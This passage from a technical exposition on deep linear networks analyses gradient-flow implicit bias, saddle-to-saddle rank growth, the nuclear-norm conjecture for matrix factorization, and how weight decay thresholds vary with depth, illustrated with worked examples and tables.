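and K⁻¹ is not a Hessian. Azulay and colleagues found a way round this. Multiplying the speed of the flow by a positive function of w changes when the map reaches each point but leaves its path and its end point the same. If we multiply K⁻¹ by ‖w‖^(1/2), it becomes the Hessian of Q(w) = (2/3)‖w‖^(3/2), and the rest of the argument goes through. The gradient of this Q is w/‖w‖^(1/2). Its unseen part stays constant, which we already know from the fixed first-layer weights. The same calculation works for balanced networks of any depth N, with Q proportional to ‖w‖^(1+1/N).

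Azulay and colleagues proved this in 2021 under the assumption that training converges to an exact fit. In November 2026, Vega and colleagues removed that assumption for two balanced layers, provided that the initial error is below that of the zero map. The main difficulty is to show that the path stays away from w = 0, where the function Q has no second derivatives. It stays away because the error never rises back to the zero map's value. They prove that the path exists for all time, that the excess error falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t, and that w converges. Their proof covers any convex differentiable loss that has a minimum and a locally Lipschitz gradient. The closed-form limit given earlier holds whenever the minimizers are the solutions of a linear system.

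The change of speed works for an unbalanced network with one hidden unit if the squared output weight is at least the sum of the squared first-layer weights. With several unbalanced units, each would need its own change of speed, but the training path can have only one. We therefore have no general function that training minimizes in that case. The minimum-norm limit for tiny starts still holds, because it depends only on the fixed first-layer weights and the conserved imbalances.

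### Which factorization of the solution

Weight settings that compute the same end-to-end map differ in sharpness. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, and it measures how steeply the loss rises around a minimum. For a two-layer chain with weights a and b, where ab = 2 and the input is 1, the sharpness is a² + b², which is 4 at (√2, √2) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.02).

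Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, prove that minima can be arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the scaling used here, the sharpness of any minimum is at least

N‖w*X‖²/‖w*‖^(2/N),

which grows roughly in proportion to depth. For the chain this is exactly 4. The bound limits the step size too, because gradient descent generally cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. In their experiments, the largest step size at which training succeeded matched the flattest minimum at each depth.

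Gradient flow from small initial weights ends close to the flattest factorization. It conserves certain differences between layers, so these stay small and the final layers have almost equal norms. Each layer is close to rank one, and its output direction nearly matches the direction to which the next layer responds. Marion and Chizat prove that the final sharpness is then within a constant factor of the lower bound. The factor depends mainly on how unequal the eigenvalues of XXᵀ are, and not on width or depth. The result holds, for example, when one layer starts at zero and the others are drawn from a Gaussian with small variance. They prove a similar bound for layers that start near the identity.

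Their theorems on where gradient flow ends cover only data with a single least-squares solution. They leave the case of many solutions to future work. All the minima in their setting make the same predictions, so a flatter one is no better on new data. When there are many solutions, flatness doesn't identify the minimum-norm map. In the example f = v(a·x_1 + b·x_2), the training loss doesn't depend on b. With a = v = √2, the sharpness is 4 for every b, so the minimum that computes (2, 4.24) is as flat as the one that computes the minimum-norm map, (2, 0).

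## Does starting near zero favour low-rank solutions?

The end-to-end map has rank at most 1 when there is a single output, but its rank can be higher when there are several. In that case, a deep linear model that starts near zero learns the singular directions of the target map one after another, strongest first, so the rank of its map grows gradually and stays low for much of training. This low rank is temporary if the data determine the map completely, but it can last to the end of training if some outputs are missing from the data. Weight decay can also produce low rank, but it is off here (λ = 0).

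### One direction at a time

Suppose that XXᵀ = I, so that the excess loss is ½‖W − W*‖², and that W* has singular values σ_1 > σ_2 > …. Suppose also that the layers start balanced and the initial map already has the singular directions of W*. The directions then evolve separately, and each singular value p_i of the end-to-end map follows the equation for a chain of equal weights,

dp_i/dt = N p_i^(2−2/N)(σ_i − p_i).

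For two layers, a small p_i grows like e^(2σ_i t), so a direction with twice the singular value grows at twice the exponential rate. The table gives an example with W* = diag(1, 0.5) and both singular values starting at 10⁻⁶.

| Layers N | Time until p_1 = 0.5 | Time until p_2 = 0.25 | p_2 when p_1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 99 | 198 | 0.000008 |
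| 4 | 500 | 999 | 0.000004 |

A single layer learns both directions at the same time. The two-layer network's map is close to diag(1, 0) between its two learning times, near the saddle where the network has learned only the stronger direction. At t = 10, the map is diag(0.998, 0.021). The excess loss stays near 0.625 at first, drops to a plateau of about 0.125, and then falls to zero. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Dividing the initial singular values by 1,000 lengthens the plateaus and delays learning of the two directions by 3.5 and 6.9 time units in the two-layer network.

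Gidel and colleagues proved that two-layer networks learn in this order even if the inputs are not whitened, provided that the input covariance nearly shares its directions with YXᵀ. They measured how far three image datasets violate this condition, on a scale where 0 means it holds exactly. The violation was about 0.03 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for ImageNet, compared with about 0.7 on all three for the assumption of whitened inputs. They also trained models to reproduce 1,000 synthetic 20-dimensional inputs generated from five hidden factors. The sum of the map's singular values rose in steps with two layers and smoothly with one.

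Without whitening, "strongest" refers to the singular values of YXᵀ, which set the growth rates near zero. Suppose one input direction has s = 1 and signal 1, and another has s = 4 and signal 1.5. Their final values are 1 and 0.375. The network learns the second direction first, although fitting it lowers the loss by 0.28, compared with 0.5 for the other.

### Alignment before the loss falls

A random start doesn't share the singular directions of W*, but a small one soon acquires them. Near zero, W is negligible next to W*, and for two layers with whitened inputs the layer equations become approximately

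dW_1/dt = W_2ᵀW* and dW_2/dt = W*W_1ᵀ.

Near zero, the gradient descent equations are approximately linear, and the parts of the layers along the i-th singular direction grow like e^(σ_i t). The direction with the largest singular value therefore outgrows the others while all of them are still tiny. Power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeated multiplication, works the same way.

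Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) separated the two stages in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. In their model, the output layer starts at zero and the first layer starts at √(2ρ) times a random matrix with orthonormal rows. As ρ goes to zero, the loss at any fixed time approaches its initial value, while the map's singular directions turn towards those of W*. The squared error in the top k directions shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−2(σ_k−σ_{k+1})t). For the top direction of diag(1, 0.5), the exponential factor is e^(−t). The i-th singular value becomes visible only at about t = ln(1/ρ)/(2σ_i).

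If the map has hundreds of singular values, they can lie so close together that the separate steps disappear. Martin and colleagues proved that, as the layer sizes grow in proportion to one another, the steps merge into a continuous front that moves from the largest singular values to the smallest. Their simulations with 500 inputs and 500 outputs matched the predicted curves.

Gradient descent escapes each later saddle the way it escapes the origin. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), the optimal escape direction in a linear network is balanced and has rank one, so the network adds one direction and then approaches the next saddle.

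### When the data fix the map

The plateaus delay convergence to the least-squares solution W* but don't prevent it. With two layers and a wide enough hidden layer, gradient descent still reaches W* from almost every starting point, whatever the rank of W*. It gives a map of lower rank only if training stops early.

In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2021), Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues worked out how long each low-rank stage lasts when the target is symmetric and every layer starts at α times the identity. In one experiment, the target was a 200 × 200 matrix with nonzero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, and the network had two layers with α = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01. The effective rank, defined as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one, starts at 200 because all the initial singular values are equal, and soon falls to about 1. It then rises to plateaus near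 1.5 and 1.6, the values for the best approximations of rank 2 and rank 3. The two-layer formula gives learning times of roughly 60, 110 and 460 steps for the three eigenvalues.

Chou and colleagues' identity start can also permanently lower the rank. Every layer starts at the same multiple of the identity, so the weights corresponding to each eigenvalue of the target stay equal across layers during training. If the eigenvalue is negative, the product of these weights cannot become negative to match it, and the weights shrink to zero. Chou and colleagues proved that the learned map then converges to the target with its negative eigenvalues set to zero. Starting one layer at a slightly smaller multiple of the identity allows the weights to differ, and training recovers every eigenvalue.

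### When outputs are missing

A shortage of training inputs is not enough to reveal a preference for low rank. The previous section's argument about the first layer also applies to several outputs, so a network that fits the data after starting from tiny weights ends near the minimum-norm solution YX⁺, just as a single layer does. If exact fits exist, this solution has the same rank as Y, which is the lowest rank an exact fit can have. It also has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of any exact fit.

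The result changes if the training inputs cover every direction but some entries of the targets are missing. In matrix completion, we know some entries b_ij of a matrix and want to estimate the others. A deep linear model can represent the matrix as its end-to-end map, with the loss

½ Σ (W_ij − b_ij)²,

where the sum runs only over the observed entries. A single layer leaves each unobserved entry at its initial value, since that entry doesn't affect the loss.

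Suppose the matrix is 2 × 2 and we observe W_11 = W_12 = W_21 = 1. A single layer that starts at zero leaves W_22 = 0, so its map has rank 2. Two layers with tiny initial values end near W_22 = 1, the value that gives rank 1. The error gradient at zero is zero in the missing position, but its strongest singular direction is nonzero there, so the network fills in the missing entry as it grows along that direction.

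The rank-1 completion also has the smallest nuclear norm, 2, compared with 2.24 when W_22 = 0. We therefore can't use examples like this one to determine whether training from initial values near zero minimizes the nuclear norm or the rank.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proposed that gradient descent starting near zero favours solutions with low nuclear norm. They studied symmetric two-layer models, W = UUᵀ, in which each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries of W. In one experiment, they took 300 random measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, which has 1,275 independent entries. Gradient descent on a full-size U, starting close to zero, reconstructed the matrix well. Gradient descent on the entries of W also fitted the measurements but reconstructed the matrix poorly. When U started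 with norm 0.0001, the solution's nuclear norm was almost exactly the smallest possible. The solutions still had low nuclear norm with only 25 measurements, far too few to recover the matrix.

They conjectured that if the trained map approaches an exact fit to the measurements as the starting map shrinks to zero, that fit has the smallest nuclear norm of all exact fits. This would explain the good reconstructions, because researchers already knew that minimizing the nuclear norm recovers low-rank matrices from enough suitable measurements.

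Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute. Such matrices share a set of eigenvectors, and if U starts at a multiple of the identity, W keeps those eigenvectors throughout training. Only the eigenvalues change, and they behave like the entries of a diagonal network, where starting near zero leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. The proof fails if the matrices don't commute, because the order in which training applies the measurements then affects the result. Requiring them to commute is a serious restriction, since measurements with commuting symmetric n × n matrices depend only on the n diagonal entries of W in the shared basis. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, calls the assumption unrealistic for most practical settings.

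### Evidence from deeper networks

Arora, Cohen, Hu and Luo tested the conjecture with deeper products in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). They completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 using networks of two, three and four layers, with hidden layers wide enough not to limit the rank. When they observed few entries, the three- and four-layer networks reconstructed the matrices more accurately than the two-layer one, and the factorizations also did better than minimizing the nuclear norm directly.

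One possible explanation was that each depth minimizes a different quantity, such as the sum of a lower power of the singular values, which penalizes small ones more heavily. But when they extended the proof for commuting measurements to every depth, they got the nuclear norm each time, which ruled out the simplest version of that explanation. They suggested that there might be no norm that describes the preference, and that researchers should study the training path instead.

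For balanced layers, the path has a simple law. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and let p be a singular value of W with output direction u and input direction v. Then

dp/dt = −N p^(2−2/N) uᵀGv.

This is the equation for a chain of equal weights with −uᵀGv in place of the error. With two or more layers, the factor p^(2−2/N) again makes large singular values change faster relative to small ones, and more so as depth increases. Training therefore favours low rank, but this does not show that it minimizes any particular function of the final map.

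### A case where every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, used the same law to find a problem where low norm and low rank conflict. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix with observed entries W_12 = W_21 = 1 and W_22 = 0, and W_11 unobserved. The nuclear norm of an exact fit is smallest when W_11 = 0. Every exact fit has rank 2, but as W_11 grows, the smaller singular value approaches zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank 1.

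For N ≥ 2, the law prevents a positive singular value from reaching zero in finite time, so the determinant W_11W_22 − W_12W_21 keeps its initial sign. If the determinant starts positive, W_11 must grow without bound as training fits the data, because W_12W_21 approaches 1 while W_22 approaches 0. For example, when W_22 is 0.01 and the off-diagonal entries are 1, W_11 is above 100.

Razin and Cohen proved that every norm of W then grows at least in proportion to one over the square root of the loss, up to an additive constant. Meanwhile the effective rank, which they define through the entropy of the singular values, falls towards 1. For common random starts, the determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the weights are. The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero. They proved that it does for two-layer networks whose end-to-end map starts as α times the identity,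 with α at most 1. In their experiments, W_11 grew as the loss fell in deeper networks too, and the growth was clearest with three or more layers.

The effect also occurs without divergence. If the observed value of W_22 is 0.01 instead of 0, any exact fit with a positive determinant has W_11 of at least 100, while the fit with the smallest nuclear norm has W_11 = 0.01.

However, this example does not refute the 2017 conjecture as formally stated, which covers only symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. In this problem, all such matrices satisfy W_11W_22 ≥ 1, so when W_22 = 0.01, the smallest nuclear norm also requires W_11 = 100.

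### Greedy rank growth

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, found a counterexample that meets the formal conditions. It is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with three observed values, W_13 = 1, W_14 = 100 and W_23 = 100, and their mirror images. One completion has rank 2 and the smallest possible nuclear norm, 400. Another has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. They proved that gradient flow converges to the rank-1 completion as its starting values approach zero.

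The reason is that training behaves like a greedy algorithm, which they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. The algorithm starts from the zero map and repeats three steps:

- Find the direction in which adding a small rank-one matrix lowers the loss fastest.
- Add a tiny amount of that matrix to the current map.
- Run gradient descent among maps of the new rank until it stops, and finish if the map is a global minimum.

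In the counterexample, the first round reaches an exact fit, so the algorithm never tries rank 2. It doesn't compare the nuclear norms of the two completions. It also doesn't search for the lowest possible rank, and an early choice of direction can make it miss a low-rank fit that a different choice would have found.

For two layers, Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the first round of this algorithm as the initial weights shrink to zero, provided that the strongest direction at zero is unique. For later rounds, they had to assume that the path approaches each saddle in a suitable way. They also compared gradient descent with the algorithm on random 20 × 20 matrices of rank 3 with 30% of the entries observed, using 20 random starts for each initial size. Gradient descent's path came closer to the greedy path as the initial weights shrank.

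They also explained why depth makes the preference easier to see. If the singular values start at α, then when a two-layer network has just learned its first direction, its second singular value is of order α^(1−μ_2/μ_1), where μ_1 and μ_2 are the strengths of the two directions at zero. In the earlier example with strengths 1 and 0.5, this is the square root of 10⁻⁶, or 0.001. With three or more layers, the second singular value is still of order α, as the last column of the table shows. Two-layer networks therefore need much smaller initial weights to come equally close to low rank. Adding layers beyond three doesn't improve the order. The theorem for deeper networks covers only identity starts and the first round.

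### Where the question stands

The counterexamples show that training doesn't always minimize the nuclear norm, but they don't show when it recovers the true matrix. For two layers, researchers have proved recovery under the restricted isometry property, which means the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. *Compressive Sensing* gives the current form of the result. With high probability, gradient descent from a small random start gets close to a true d × d matrix of rank r when the number of random Gaussian measurements is proportional to κ⁶r²d. Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of the true matrix. Nobody knows whether the factors κ⁶ and r² are necessary, and the extension to three or more layers was still open in August 2026.

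These theorems don't apply to matrix completion, because a rank-one matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has all its measurements equal to zero. They also can't show whether gradient descent favours low rank or low nuclear norm, since minimizing the nuclear norm recovers the same matrix under such conditions.

The greedy description is also incomplete. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of saddle-to-saddle dynamics for certain linear and two-layer nonlinear networks, but calls the full course of training an open problem, especially in deeper networks. For deep linear networks, Martin and colleagues point out that even the order of alignment and growth has not been rigorously explained.

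In *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) study divergence like that in Razin and Cohen's example. They note that many theories assume bounded weights, but in experiments the low-rank preference persists even when the weights grow without limit. As the factors grow, they line up with a few directions. Hou, Sra and Yurtsever also propose a modified model that bounds the outer factors and puts the scale in a diagonal matrix between them. In their experiments, this model gave solutions that were truly low rank, not just approximately so.

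Part of the preference for low-rank solutions may come from multiplying layers together rather than from gradient descent. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) replaced training with random guessing, drawing weights until they fitted the observed data. They proved that for matrix factorization the predictions from guessing get worse as the layers get wider, and that gradient descent does better in this case. The predictions from guessing improve as layers are added. A product of many random matrices usually has one singular value much larger than the rest, so even random weights tend to give a deep network a map close to low rank.

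## When does weight decay drive the network to zero?

Weight decay (λ > 0) shrinks a single layer but never reduces it to zero unless the targets do not vary with the inputs. It drives a two-layer network to zero exactly when λ is at least as large as the strongest signal in the data. With three or more layers, the outcome also depends on the initial weights, because zero is a local minimum of the loss for every positive λ.

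### Decay removes imbalance

Without weight decay, training conserves the imbalance W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1} − W_iW_iᵀ between adjacent layers. With decay, the term −λW_i adds −2λW_iW_iᵀ to the rate of change of W_iW_iᵀ, and the same happens for W_{i+1}ᵀW_{i+1}. The data terms still cancel, so the imbalance at time t is e^(−2λt) times its initial value.

With weight decay, every limit of training is therefore balanced. Consider a two-layer chain with input 1, target 2 and initial weights (100, 0.02). Without decay, the weights never change because the chain already fits the target exactly. With λ = 0.1, the difference between the squared weights falls from 10,000 to 0.008 by t = 70, and both weights converge to 1.378.

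Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, proved that a factorization of a full-rank end-to-end map into square layers has the smallest possible sum of squared weights exactly when it is balanced. They also studied a flow that lowers half this sum while holding the map fixed, and found that the imbalance shrinks as e^(−2t), which is the rate above with λ = 1.

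A penalty on the imbalance itself would balance the layers without pulling the map towards zero. Pfaff and Uhlenbeck (2026), in *The Continuum Limit of the Deep Linear Network*, favour such a penalty for very deep networks. They let the depth go to infinity while each layer approaches the identity. The sum of squared weights then becomes infinite, but a suitably scaled penalty on squared imbalance has a finite limit.

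### One equation per direction

Suppose that XXᵀ and YXᵀ share their directions, so that XXᵀr_j = κ_jr_j and YXᵀr_j = η_jl_j, where the r_j are perpendicular unit vectors and so are the l_j. Whitened data always satisfy this condition. The number κ_j is the input variance along r_j, which earlier sections wrote as s_j, and η_j is the size of the signal. (In this section η does not mean the step size.)

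If the layers start balanced and aligned with these directions, each direction evolves separately. All N layers have the same singular value u in that direction, and it follows

du/dt = −u^(N−1)(κu^N − η) − λu.

The end-to-end map has the singular value p = u^N. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) derives this equation and uses it to work out what happens at each depth. The paper averages the loss over the examples and omits the factors of ½. If κ and η are also averages, the only difference is that time runs twice as fast in the paper.

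The equation describes gradient flow on the function

V(u) = κu^(2N)/(2N) − ηu^N/N + λu²/2,

and N·V(u) is the direction's contribution to the loss, apart from a constant. For N = 1, the only minimum is the ridge value η/(κ + λ).

### Two layers

For N = 2 the equation becomes du/dt = u(η − λ − κu²). From any positive u, the end-to-end value p = u² converges to

max((η − λ)/κ, 0).

Weight decay adds λ to the input variance in a single-layer network, but subtracts λ from the signal η in a two-layer network. With two layers, a direction therefore vanishes once λ ≥ η. In the first section's example, the signal was 2, so the direction remained at λ = 0.5 but vanished at λ = 3.

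Exactly at the threshold λ = η, the terms proportional to u cancel, leaving du/dt = −κu³. The solution is

p(t) = p(0)/(1 + 2κp(0)t),

so p shrinks like 1/t instead of exponentially. Suppose η = κ = 1 and p starts at 0.5. By t = 100, p has reached 0.1 with λ = 0.9 and 0.0000000002 with λ = 1.1. With λ = 1 it is still 0.005. Ladewig and colleagues compare this to the slowing down of physical systems at a continuous phase transition.

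Below the threshold, almost every start still avoids zero. In a two-layer chain with input 1 and target s, the sum of the weights obeys

d(w_1 + w_2)/dt = (s − p − λ)(w_1 + w_2).

As without decay, only starts with w_1 = −w_2 end at zero if λ < s.

### Weight decay as a nuclear-norm penalty

In balanced layers, each singular value p_j of the end-to-end map appears as p_j^(1/N) in every layer, so the sum of all squared weights is N Σ p_j^(2/N). No factorization of the map has a smaller sum. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, minimizing the loss over the weights therefore gives the same maps as minimizing

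½‖WX − Y‖² + (λN/2) Σ p_j^(2/N).

The penalty is the ridge penalty for N = 1 and λ times the nuclear norm for N = 2. The two-layer result holds because the nuclear norm of W_2W_1 is at most ‖W_2‖‖W_1‖, which is at most ½(‖W_2‖² + ‖W_1‖²), and both inequalities are equalities for a balanced factorization.

So weight decay on two layers penalizes the nuclear norm, which small starting weights alone do not always minimize. In the earlier completion problem, with observed entries W_11 = W_12 = W_21 = 1 and λ = 0.1, weight decay on a single layer shrinks the observed entries to 0.909 and the missing one to zero. With two layers, the minimum of the loss is the rank-1 matrix with W_11 = 0.985, W_12 = W_21 = 0.908 and W_22 = 0.837.

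With three layers, the penalty on a singular value p is 1.5λp^(2/3). Its slope is infinite at p = 0, while the slope of the squared error there is finite, so increasing p slightly from zero always raises the loss.

### Three or more layers

Near u = 0, the data push u up with a force ηu^(N−1), while decay pulls it down with a force λu. For N ≥ 3, decay is stronger when u is small enough, whatever the values of η and λ. In *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved the corresponding result for whole networks with one output. Setting all the weights to zero always gives a local minimum if the network has at least two hidden layers (depth D ≥ 2 in their notation, where N = D + 1).

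With three or more layers, the Hessian at zero comes from the penalty alone and is λ times the identity. With two layers, it has eigenvalues λ − η_j and λ + η_j, so zero is a strict saddle if λ is below the largest η_j.

Nonzero critical points satisfy

λ = ηu^(N−2) − κu^(2N−2).

As u increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to a maximum and then falls. If λ is below the maximum, the equation has two solutions. The larger one is a minimum of V, and the smaller one is a barrier between this minimum and zero. Gradient descent ends at the nonzero minimum if it starts above the barrier and at zero if it starts below.

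The maximum occurs at u^N = (η/κ)(N−2)/(2N−2). The nonzero minimum therefore exists only for λ below

λ_exist = (ηN/(2N−2)) · (η(N−2)/(κ(2N−2)))^((N−2)/N).

Zero can become the global minimum before the other minimum disappears. The two have equal loss when V(u) = 0 and V′(u) = 0 at the same positive u. Solving these equations gives u^N = (η/κ)(N−2)/(N−1) and

λ_global = (η/(N−1)) · (η(N−2)/(κ(N−1)))^((N−2)/N).

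The table gives both thresholds for η = κ = 1.

| Layers N | λ_global: zero becomes the global minimum | λ_exist: the nonzero minimum disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.385 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.254 |

When a deep network fits this example, its layers have size close to 1, so N layers incur a total penalty of about Nλ/2. Fitting removes an error of ½, so zero has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 1/N. Gradient flow still stays at the nonzero minimum as long as the data can balance the decay in each layer. The largest λ for which this is possible approaches η²/(4κ) as depth grows.

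Unlike the two-layer threshold, these thresholds depend on the input variance as well as the signal. Both scale as η^(2−2/N)/κ^(1−2/N), so the number of layers can change which direction vanishes first as λ rises. Suppose one direction has κ = 1 and η = 1, and another has κ = 4 and η = 1.5. With two or three layers, the first direction vanishes at a lower λ. With four or more, the second does, because its larger signal no longer makes up for its larger input variance.

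### Which starts end at zero

With η = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, a single layer ends at 0.909 and two layers end at 0.9. Deeper networks that keep the direction end at almost the same value, but they need larger starting weights to keep it.

| Layers N | Barrier (value of every weight) | Loss at the barrier minus loss at zero | Final map from above the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.0005 | 0.896 |
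| 4 | 0.318 | 0.010 | 0.894 |
| 5 | 0.468 | 0.033 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 0.756 | 0.227 | 0.890 |

The barrier is close to (λ/η)^(1/(N−2)), which approaches 1 as depth grows. In a ten-layer network, 0.7 would normally count as a large starting value for every weight, and without decay the network fits the example in only a few time units. With λ = 0.1, the same network ends at zero, even though the nonzero minimum has a slightly lower loss.

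The next table covers chains with one number per layer, input 1 and target 1. Each entry is the final end-to-end map.

| Start | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1, any start | 1 | 0.909 | 0.625 | 0.455 |
| N = 2, equal positive weights | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| N = 2, (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N = 3, all weights 1 | 1 | 0.896 | 0 | 0 |
| N = 3, (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.896 | 0 | 0 |
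| N = 3, all weights 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N = 3, (2, 0, 0) | 0, weights stay at (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N = 10, all weights 1 | 1 | 0.890 | 0 | 0 |
| N = 10, all weights 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is positive and the map converges to zero, all the weights converge to zero too. At the start (2, 0, 0), the loss gradient is zero for every weight, so the first weight decays as 2e^(−λt) and the network still learns nothing. The first layer's response to unseen directions decays to zero at the same exponential rate, at any depth.

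The start (1, 1, 0) also has a zero product, but the first two weights give the third a coupling of 1. The third weight grows before the other two have decayed much, and the loss soon falls below its value at zero. Since the loss never rises under gradient flow, training can no longer end at zero. The same holds for any network whose loss, including the penalty, is below ½‖Y‖² at any time.

For N ≥ 3, decay also makes failure more common. Without decay, a chain fails only from a set of starts with measure zero. With decay, zero is a local minimum that attracts all sufficiently close weights, so if training from one start ends at zero, training from every start close enough to it does too. The starts that fail therefore have positive measure, and a random start can be one of them.

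### Data without shared directions

The formulas so far assume aligned data, but one simple bound needs no such assumption. Let η_1 be the largest singular value of YXᵀ, and let m be the norm ‖W_i‖ of the largest layer. Multiplying that layer's equation by the layer itself shows that

½ d(m²)/dt ≤ η_1m^N − λm².

For N ≥ 3, every network whose initial m is below (λ/η_1)^(1/(N−2)) therefore shrinks to zero, whether or not it starts balanced. For N = 2, every network shrinks to zero if λ > η_1, whatever its initial size.

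For two layers and one output, Ziyin and colleagues proved in 2022 that zero is the global minimum exactly when the signal is no larger than λ. If the layers have different decay strengths, the geometric mean of the two replaces λ. The result holds for any input covariance. Their analysis also covers noise in the hidden units, such as dropout, which switches units off at random during training.

We can also find the nonzero limits for one output. Multiplying the first layer's equation by the product of the upper layers, and using the fact that the limit is balanced, gives

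w = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + μI)⁻¹, with μ = λ/‖w‖^(2−2/N).

A deep network therefore ends at a ridge solution, but its effective penalty μ grows as the map shrinks. Suppose XXᵀ = diag(4, 1), YXᵀ = (1, 1) and λ = 0.5. The least-squares solution is (0.25, 1), and a single layer ends at (0.222, 0.667). With two layers, μ is 0.875 and the map ends at (0.205, 0.533). At λ = 1.4, just below the threshold of √2, the two-layer map is about (0.004, 0.004). The two entries approach zero together because they share the upper layer.

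For networks with three or more layers and one output, the exact thresholds depend on the whole input covariance. Ziyin and colleagues give bounds that replace κ with the smallest or largest input variance. Without dropout, these bounds match λ_exist and λ_global when all input variances are equal. In deep networks, dropout can greatly increase the signal needed for a nonzero solution. With hidden layers of width d and noise variance σ², the square of that signal grows by a factor of about 1 + σ²/d per layer.

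Ziyin and colleagues warn that common initialization methods can place a network in the basin of attraction of zero. For three layers of width d with standard random weights, they estimate that this happens when the signal is well below λ/√d. They also trained three-layer networks with nonlinear hidden units and width 32 on synthetic data. These networks stayed at the zero solution when the signal was weak, but linear regression never did.

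The initial values may not be the cause of these failures, however. With unit input variance, a deep linear model has no nonzero minimum if its signal is below λ/√32 and does not exceed about 1,700. Weaker decay would therefore help, but larger initial values would not. The same paper also reports that strong decay reduces the performance of ResNet18, an image classifier, to that of a trivial model.

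Ladewig and colleagues found that in two-layer networks with several outputs, the last remaining singular direction of the learned map vanishes at λ = η_1, whether or not the data are aligned. When the data are not aligned, the map's singular directions rotate as λ changes. Just below η_1, the remaining direction is the strongest direction of YXᵀ, and as λ goes to zero, the directions approach those of the best-fitting maps. The researchers have no exact solution for deeper networks with unaligned data, but their simulations showed similar transitions.

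### Losing one direction at a time

When a map has several singular directions, each has its own thresholds, so its rank falls in steps as λ rises. Ladewig and colleagues simulated networks with whitened inputs and signals of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. The formulas give these thresholds:

| Signal η | N = 2: direction vanishes | N = 3: λ_global | N = 3: λ_exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.441 |
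| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.095 |

At λ = 0.25, for example, the two-layer network keeps all three directions. A three-layer network can keep only the strongest.

As λ increases, each singular value shrinks continuously to zero in a two-layer network but drops to zero abruptly in a three-layer one. If we train a three-layer network with weak decay and then raise λ slowly, its strongest singular value falls gradually from 0.95 to 0.24, then drops to zero when λ passes 0.441. For λ between 0.371 and 0.441, this singular value stays above zero even though setting it to zero would lower the loss. In simulations that changed λ gradually, the singular values closely matched the calculated ones.

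As λ decreases again, a two-layer network recovers each direction once λ falls below that direction's threshold, as long as the weights are not exactly zero. But a three-layer network that has reached zero stays there at every positive λ, a dependence on the past called hysteresis. Noise in the gradients can carry a network over the barrier, but Ladewig and colleagues expect this to be rare.

The maps that decay stabilizes are closely related to the saddles of the loss without decay. In the earlier example with XXᵀ = I and W* = diag(2, 1), the loss has critical points at four end-to-end maps when λ = 0. With three layers and λ = 0.1, each diagonal entry of a stable map is either zero or slightly smaller than that of W*.

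| End-to-end map | Loss, including the penalty | Type for N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1.920, 0.896) | 0.38 | Global minimum |
| diag(1.920, 0) | 0.73 | Local minimum |
| diag(0, 0.896) | 2.14 | Strict saddle |
| 0 | 2.50 | Local minimum |

At diag(1.920, 0), adding the missing direction with size t in every layer lowers the error by order t³ but raises the penalty by order t². The penalty increase is larger for small t, so decay turns this degenerate saddle into a local minimum. At diag(0, 0.896), the rotation that lowers the loss without decay doesn't make the weights larger, so it also lowers the loss with decay. There are further saddles at the barriers. With two layers, the map diag(1.9, 0.9) is the global minimum, and the other three critical points are strict saddles.

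### The complete list of critical points

Taghvaei, Kim and Mehta (2017) gave the first evidence that decay creates bad minima in linear networks, in *How regularization affects the critical points in linear networks*. They studied a different model, with a continuum of layers that each change their input only slightly. Every critical point of this model is a global minimum without decay, but they found that even a tiny amount of decay creates saddles and local minima that are not global.

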